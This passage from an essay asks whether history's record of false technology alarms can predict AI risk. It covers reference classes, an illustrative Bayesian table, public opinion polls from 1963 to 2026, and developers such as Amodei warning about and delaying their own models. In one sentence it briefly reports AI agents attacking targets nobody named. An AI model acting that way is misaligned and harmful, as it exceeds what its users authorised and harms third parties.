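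People have also expected too little of technology. Mokyr and colleagues recall that during the Depression the economist Alvin Hansen feared innovation was largely exhausted. He published this view in 1938, shortly before the longest boom in modern history. Experts' poor record at forecasting technology is a reason to doubt both confident reassurance and confident alarm.

Past technology's good record on jobs may not extend to AI. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* raises the same concern as Kulveit and colleagues, that machines can now replace mental as well as manual labor, and compares people with horses. Railways created work for horses throughout the nineteenth century, because goods had to be hauled to and from stations. An economist in 1900 could have concluded from decades of steam power that machines were good for horses. The number of horses and mules in the United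 States peaked at about 26 million during the First World War and fell to about 3 million by 1960, because engines could do the rest of their work.

The comparison with horses has limits, since people can own shares, vote, and decide what to buy. But it shows that a long record of demand can fail to predict future demand. Horses stayed in demand as long as there was something that only they could do cheaply, and nobody could have told from the record when that would end.

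### Alarms that people acted on

As Jonas saw, a warning can also look false because people acted on it. Palladium cites smog, acid rain and CFCs as problems that industry proved well able to solve, but it also mentions that most wealthy countries made anti-pollution equipment compulsory. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated a world in which nobody had restricted CFCs, and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been destroyed by 2065. Counting the CFC warning as a false alarm would mean holding its success in preventing harm against the people who gave it.

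Anyone whose warning proved false can use that defence, so we need a way to check it, such as looking at places that did little or nothing. In the late 1990s governments and companies spent perhaps $300 billion repairing computers that stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, partly because of the repairs. But Italy started late, spent much less and also had few problems, which suggests that a good part of the money was wasted.

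Another check is whether the warning led to the remedy. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. That did not happen, largely because farmers planted new high-yield varieties of wheat and rice. Norman Borlaug's wheat was reaching India before the book came out, so Ehrlich can't take credit for the remedy. His alarm was false, and the wider fear of overpopulation harmed people. In 1976 the Indian government, encouraged by Western donors, sterilised more than six million men in a single year, many of them under pressure or by force.

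### Disasters that leave no historians

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy mention the argument that AI will not cause a catastrophe on this scale because nothing has so far. The lack of a precedent is reasonable evidence for most disasters, but it is flawed evidence for extinction because a surviving species can never find its own extinction in its records, however dangerous its past was.

Imagine 2,000 planets with people like us. On half of them a new technology is harmless, and on each of the others it has a 50% chance of killing everyone. Afterwards about 1,500 planets still have people, and historians on all of them can truthfully write that the doomsayers were wrong. But about 500 of those planets had faced a 50% chance of extinction, so the doomsayers there had an excellent case.

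The historians' survival may still be some evidence that their planet is safe. Before the technology arrived, each planet had a 1 in 2 chance of being a dangerous one, and among the survivors the proportion is 1 in 3. Some philosophers would not count survival as evidence at all, since nobody could have observed anything else. The flaw also affects only extinction. Many people survive lesser catastrophes, and if modern technology were extremely dangerous, we might expect to have seen it kill a tenth of humanity at least once. The First World War killed about 1% of the people then alive and the Second about 3%, which gives the sceptics some support.

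### Which past cases does AI resemble?

The third premise depends on the choice of reference class, the set of past cases with which we compare a new one. Grady and Castro chose new media. This is a good choice for a program that writes stories and songs, because novels, records and films also made a great deal of new material cheap, and critics exaggerated the harm. It is a much worse choice for agents that break into computers, because an agent can take actions its user did not ask for, which a novel cannot do.

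If AI is more like industrial machinery, the record suggests long-term gains, with serious harm to some workers along the way. With weapons, some people correctly warned that the next war would kill more civilians from the air, but it did not end civilisation as others expected. Hazardous substances have perhaps the most worrying history, because people often ignored true warnings for decades. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 on the harm done by asbestos dust, but Britain did not ban asbestos until 1999.

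Nothing in these classes acts for itself. Living things introduced to a new place are a closer comparison. In 1935 Australian scientists released cane toads in Queensland to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. Walter Froggatt, a retired government entomologist, warned that the toads could become as great a pest as the rabbit. The toads ate few of the beetles, and Australia now probably has more than 200 million toads. Unlike the toads, AI systems have developers who can test and retrain them before release.

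Some people judge a prediction by who is making it. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* sets warnings about AI beside a list of more than 200 predictions of the end of the world. All those predictions failed, but most came from religious traditions and few offered a mechanism that anyone could examine. Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, considers a much smaller group, the experts who have been warning about AI for ten years. They correctly predicted that AI would advance faster than almost anyone believed, while the critics who called it hype were repeatedly wrong. This record is a good reason to discount the critics who said that AI had stopped improving. It is weaker support for the warnings of catastrophe, because someone can be right about how fast AI will advance and wrong that it will cause a catastrophe.

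No rule settles which class of past technologies AI should be compared with, and "AI" may be too broad a subject for one class. The fear that chatbots will make pupils lazy belongs with earlier fears about radio and television, and the fear for jobs belongs with those about the power loom. The fear of a coup carried out with obedient machines belongs with fears about weapons. No class of past technologies fits misaligned AI well, which makes it hard to use history to predict either a good or a bad outcome.

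### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the choice. All the numbers here are for illustration only.

Suppose 50 past technologies caused serious alarm and 2 of those alarms proved right. If we knew nothing else about a new alarm, we would give it a 4% chance of being right. This starting estimate is called the prior.

Now suppose we find evidence that is ten times as likely to appear if the alarm is true as if it is false. We started with 2 true alarms for every 48 false ones. The evidence multiplies the weight of the true ones by ten, so the ratio becomes 20 to 48. The chance that the alarm is right rises to 20 out of 68, or about 29%.

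With a different reference class, the same evidence leads somewhere else:

| Reference class | Alarms that proved right (invented, except as noted below) | Prior | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All technologies | 2 of 50 | 4% | 29% |
| New media | 1 of 50 | 2% | 17% |
| Industrial machines | 5 of 50 | 10% | 53% |
| Weapons | 10 of 50 | 20% | 71% |
| Hazardous substances | 17 of 50 | 34% | 84% |

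The last row takes its prior from the share of cases, about a third, that Hansen and colleagues judged to be real risks. The resulting 84% is not the chance of extinction, because an alarm about a chemical proves right if the chemical merely makes people ill. The claim that AI will kill everyone is far bigger and needs a lower prior, though a history of pesticides doesn't show how much lower.

The factor of ten is also open to dispute. AI agents attacked targets nobody had named, which we would expect if training gives systems dangerous aims, but which might also happen if agents are merely clumsy and developers will soon fix them. Someone who thinks the incident only twice as likely in the first case will go from 4% to about 8%, not 29%. So the argument about the past still depends on the evidence about AI, which the sceptics had hoped to do without.

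In the first row of the table, the sceptics are still right that the alarm is probably false, with a 71% chance. But nobody would board an aeroplane with a 29% chance of crashing, or even a 4% chance. Persson (2016), in *What are the core ideas behind the Precautionary Principle?*, argues that extra caution makes sense when missing a real danger would be worse than reacting to a false one. How much caution makes sense depends on what would be lost by it. Testing AI models before release would waste some money and a few months if the alarm turned out to be false. A permanent ban could lose a great many lives that AI might have saved, and it would need much better evidence than any list of past alarms can provide.

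## Who has feared thinking machines since the 1960s, and who gives the warning now

We can't tell from the warnings of Butler, Turing and Wiener how many other people shared them. Robert S. Lee, a social psychologist at IBM, collected some of the first evidence in 1963. He asked 3,000 Americans how far they agreed with statements about computers, including "Electronic brain machines are kind of strange and frightening" and "They are going too far with these machines".

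Lee published the results in 1970 as "Social Attitudes and the Computer Revolution". He found two groups of statements, and people tended to accept or reject the statements within each group together. Harrington (1986) describes both groups in a thesis on people's anxiety about computers. People who held what Lee called the "beneficial tool of man" perspective agreed that computers would speed up science and bring a better life for the average man. Typical statements of what he called the "awesome thinking machine" perspective were that there is no limit to what these machines can do, and that someday they "may be running our lives for us".

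The two attitudes were independent, so the same person could expect computers both to improve her life and to run it. Lee thought the second attitude was not wholly negative, since people can be impressed by a machine without dreading it. But Harrington reports that those who held it felt computers had lowered the standing of human beings, much as people had felt about Darwin's theory.

Few Americans had used a computer in 1963, so most knew about computers from newspapers and cartoons. An article from Penn State describes a cartoon in which a boss tells an employee not to think, because the firm has an electronic brain for that. Computer manufacturers responded with a large public relations campaign, and even testified before Congress, to persuade people that computers would not destroy their jobs. Arthur Samuel, who told Wiener that a machine is not a genie, worked for one of these manufacturers.

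Some people in the field were less sure than the manufacturers. According to History of Information, an electrical engineer and a psychologist took up Wiener's worry in *Science* in 1962. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) discusses a poll that Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, conducted about ten years later among 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Michie asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible, but most of the rest called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". Many specialists therefore already took the danger seriously in the early 1970s, though they rarely campaigned about it.

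### Why the polls do not form a trend

In a 1971 national survey of Americans by *Time* magazine and AFIPS, a federation of computing societies, 54% agreed that computers dehumanise society by treating everyone as a number, and 40% disagreed. *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns* (1972) summarises in its title the mixed result of a national survey from about the same time.

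*Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (Ahl, 1976) repeated some of the questions from 1971 in similar words. The magazine Creative Computing, which ran the new survey, found that 37% of adults agreed that computers dehumanise, down from 54% in 1971, and called this a rather positive shift. But its 843 respondents lived in the United States and Germany, and about a third had training or experience in computing. People who know computers well are probably less inclined to find them dehumanising, so the fall may only reflect a difference in who answered.

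*A survey of attitudes toward computers*, an Australian study published in 1983, seemed to show the opposite. It used Lee's approach and found much concern about lost jobs, dehumanisation and the control computers could have over people's lives, and it suggested that attitudes might have changed since Lee's work. But according to Noble and O'Connor, in *Attitudes toward Technology as Predictors of Online Catalog Usage*, the respondents were all students at one university. They could have differed from the American public of 1963 because of their country, their age or the twenty years in between.

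More recent polls raise the same problem:

| When | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | American public | Do computers dehumanise society? | 54% agreed |
| 1975 | People in the US and Germany | Much the same | 37% of adults agreed |
| Reported in 1980 | American public | Do computers threaten privacy? | Slightly more than half agreed |
| September 2026 | American public | Does AI have the potential to destroy humanity? | 63% agreed |
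| October 2026 | American adults | Is AI developing too fast? | Most agreed |

The privacy figure comes from a survey by the pollster Louis Harris, which The Christian Science Monitor's *US weighs computers* summarises. The last two rows are the Politico poll and an AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Worry about credit records and worry about extinction are different kinds of fear, so the fall in the numbers in the 1970s and their rise to a peak in 2026 don't show a single trend. Computers have also changed. In 1971 "computer" meant a room-sized machine that belonged to a bank or a government.

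Small changes in wording can change survey answers even when the people and the subject stay the same. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers, in several ways, how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something equally bad. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% gave it at least a 10% chance. We therefore can't read much into a similar 13-point gap between two surveys of the public fifty years apart.

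Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It rose to 52% in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and was still 50% in 2025. These results are good evidence that concern spread quickly and then levelled off, but the record is too short to show whether Americans worry more about AI than their grandparents did about electronic brains. The question also doesn't separate fear of losing control from annoyance at bad customer service.

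In 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or excited about AI. In the median country, 34% were mainly concerned, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were mainly excited. People in the United States were among the most worried, whereas only 16% of South Koreans were mainly concerned. *Public Perception of AI* (2024) likewise finds that people in emerging and Asian markets tend to view AI more favourably than people in the West. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Moessner and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries before the recent chatbots existed, and also found that the mix of these four reactions differed between countries. The most capable models are on sale in most of these places, so the differences must come partly from people's circumstances and what they hear about AI.

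People also keep using technology that worries them. In 1984 Noble and O'Connor questioned users of a new computer catalogue at a university library. Nearly all of them accepted the catalogue, but many distrusted computers in general, and some agreed that computers have minds of their own that users are powerless to alter. Similarly, in the 2026 AP-NORC poll, most adults thought AI was developing too fast, and 21% had used it, or planned to use it, to learn about a candidate or ballot question in that autumn's elections. A voter can find a chatbot useful and still think that AI companies should slow down, so heavy use or strong sales would not show that people have stopped worrying.

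### Thirty years of newspaper coverage, and how people talk now

Newspapers cover a longer period than any single poll question. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) studied *New York Times* coverage of AI from January 1986 to June 2016. They had readers label passages by tone and by the hopes or fears in them. Coverage dipped in 1987, at the start of an "AI winter", when funding and interest collapsed, but grew strongly in later decades. It was consistently more hopeful than fearful, by roughly two or three to one.

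Fear of losing control of AI, however, took up a growing share of the coverage, more than three times as large by the end of the period as in the 1980s. Hopes for AI in medicine rose too. The coverage is some of the best evidence that the fear of losing control has become more common, and the rise began years before ChatGPT. But it only records what one newspaper's journalists chose to write about. In 2014 Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk both said publicly that AI might be a grave danger, and a newspaper that quotes famous people would have printed more about the danger whether or not its readers were worried.

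For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) used software to sort 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024, and nearly 1.4 million posts by verified Twitter accounts, into topics. They also interviewed 57 people who work in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI widely discussed.

The interviews revealed three main debates. The first, about method, is whether developers design an AI system from the top down or let its abilities emerge as they add computing power. The second is whether an AI system has a mind or is a passive tool. The third, about morality, is largely over whether to slow AI development down or speed it up. The interviewees fell back on familiar positions partly because they had trouble keeping up with the news, explaining AI to family and colleagues, weighing one goal against another, and deciding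 who was responsible when something went wrong.

The debate over mind is close to the one Lee recorded sixty years earlier, when his respondents also thought of the computer as a tool, a thinking machine, or both. The argument over method is newer, because in 1963 nobody outside a few laboratories had reason to think that a computer's abilities might surprise its makers. Lee's list did include the statement that "they" were going too far, but this was a complaint about scientists and engineers in general. There was no proposal to slow computing down for people to support or oppose, whereas there are now several, which people have signed.

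The study by Anthis and colleagues does not show how many people take each side. It was not meant to be a poll, and journalists, verified account holders and professionals recruited through LinkedIn are not typical of the public. It does suggest that both the people who build AI and the people who worry about it from outside argue about slowing it down.

### Makers who warned about their own work

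According to *Public Computing Intellectuals in the Age of AI Crisis* (Connolly, 2024), public alarm about AI grew in 2023 partly because some of the most prominent warnings came from the technology industry. That was unusual for computing, where manufacturers had mostly offered reassurance, though not for science.

Leo Szilard helped start the American atomic bomb project in 1939 because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In June 1945, after Germany had surrendered, he joined a committee of seven at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by physicist James Franck, that tried to prevent a surprise attack on Japan. The Franck Report asked the government to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before observers from other nations, and to seek international control of atomic weapons. It warned that without such control, other countries would catch up within a few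 years. Days later, four senior scientists advised the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb directly.

In July Szilard and 69 colleagues tried again with a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had learned the detailed terms of surrender and refused them. The general in charge of the project held the petition back, and Truman probably never saw it. The committee was right about the arms race, since the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later, but its members had no say in what the US government did with the bomb they had helped build.

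The geneticists did better because they controlled their own laboratories. Their pause in DNA research began in July 1974 with a public letter from Paul Berg and ten colleagues. Berg had already postponed his own experiment to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into bacteria that live in the human gut. Scientists largely complied until February 1975, when about 140 of them met at Asilomar. The US government issued rules for the research it funded in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years as the risks came to look smaller.

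Some critics thought the geneticists had kept too much control by deciding for themselves what the danger was and what to do about it. The meeting concentrated on laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the alteration of human genes. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held its own hearings and halted the riskier experiments at Harvard for several months. A panel of local citizens, none of them specialists in the subject, then recommended letting the work go ahead with extra precautions.

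Joseph Weizenbaum's warning grew out of people's reactions to a program he had written. ELIZA, which he described in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by turning a person's statements back into questions. He was shocked when his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private, and when some psychiatrists proposed automating therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should not give computers certain tasks, such as those of a judge or a therapist, even if computers can do them, because these tasks call for respect and understanding between people.

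Weizenbaum asked his colleagues for restraint, but few showed it. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", called his book moralistic and incoherent in a review entitled "An Unreasonable Book". Today many people confide in chatbots. Anthis and colleagues cite studies in which chatbots reduced depression and loneliness, and also cases in which an AI companion reinforced a user's delusions. The good results would not have changed Weizenbaum's mind, because he objected to substituting a machine for a human therapist at all. His argument is weakest for people who cannot afford a therapist, since they may be choosing between a machine and nobody.

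In the AI industry, both employees and chief executives have given warnings. In an open letter published on 28 July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The tools would have to come before any limit, because a government can't enforce a limit it can't check. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. That month the United States and China agreed to hold talks about AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, though not necessarily because of the letter.

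In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei wanted legislators to make frontier companies assess risks, accept outside testing and let independent evaluators into their laboratories. He also wanted the government to be able to block a risky training run, and companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and would not make new frontier models generally available until its filters against misuse improved.

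The developers' position is somewhere between those of the physicists and the geneticists. They can delay their own models, which Szilard's colleagues could not do with the bomb. But unlike Berg, they have commercial rivals, at home and in China, so they can act alone only on a small scale and need governments for the rest. Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation", which makes the larger part of the request, government action, look difficult.

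### Do the companies gain from their warnings?

Critics suspect that executives who warn about AI have something to gain. Connolly suggests that the 2023 warnings may have been "AI crisis theatre", in which executives make grand statements about catastrophe while still selling the product. An executive who says a system might overpower humanity is also saying that it is extraordinarily capable, and investors may hear only the second claim. Talk of future disaster can also distract from the harm AI is already doing to workers or to people whom automated decisions treat unfairly. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, made a different charge when he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company gets the government to write rules that suit it (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026).

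The accusation that executives' warnings were just for show was more plausible in 2023, when signing a statement had almost no consequences for an executive. Plaintiffs have since used executives' public statements against their companies in court, a risk that a marketing department would not normally take. In September 2026, subscribers sued four companies, claiming that their leaders' support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement among competitors. In November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to stop further development of the most advanced models, and cited warnings from the companies' own leaders as evidence.

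Anthropic's six-week delay is harder to judge. It hurts a company in a close race, but the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in December 2026 that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues, and other companies are not waiting. The delay may be better treated as a sign of sincerity than as a safety measure, but even that sign is ambiguous, since a reputation for caution also helps Anthropic attract staff and cautious customers.

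Some of Amodei's proposals would help large companies more than small ones, because paperwork and outside tests cost a big firm proportionately less. Others would hurt the leader most. If every company had to wait up to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build its successor, the company with the strongest model would lose ground to those behind it. Anthropic would also let officials stop its own training runs. A company that only wanted protection from competitors could have asked for less. The risk of regulatory capture lies more in details legislators would settle later, such as who writes the tests and who pays the evaluators.

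Critics of the warnings also have interests. The manufacturers who told Congress in the 1950s that electronic brains would not destroy jobs were selling computers. Investors and officials who hope AI will bring rapid growth have a reason to think the danger is exaggerated. If we ignored everyone with something to gain, we would lose much of the reassurance, much of the alarm, and most of the technical knowledge.

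People can act sincerely on a belief and still profit from it. Many developers say they build AI because less careful people would otherwise do it first, which is roughly why Szilard wanted an American bomb. This reasoning can excuse almost anything, so it helps to ask what would make the person stop. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist, joined the project at Los Alamos because he feared a German bomb, and he left at the end of 1944 when he learned that the Germans had given theirs up. Security officers suspected him of spying. Hardly any of his colleagues followed him, although they had joined for the same reason.

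Some of the people worried about AI have also left the companies building it. Geoffrey Hinton, who did much to develop the neural networks behind today's systems, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the international report on AI safety, works at a university, and Leo XIV, who gave his own warning in *Magnifica Humanitas*, doesn't sell AI models. Commercial interest can't explain why they are worried. But none of them can examine the strongest unreleased models without a company's permission, so what they know about those models' abilities depends largely on what the companies choose to show them.
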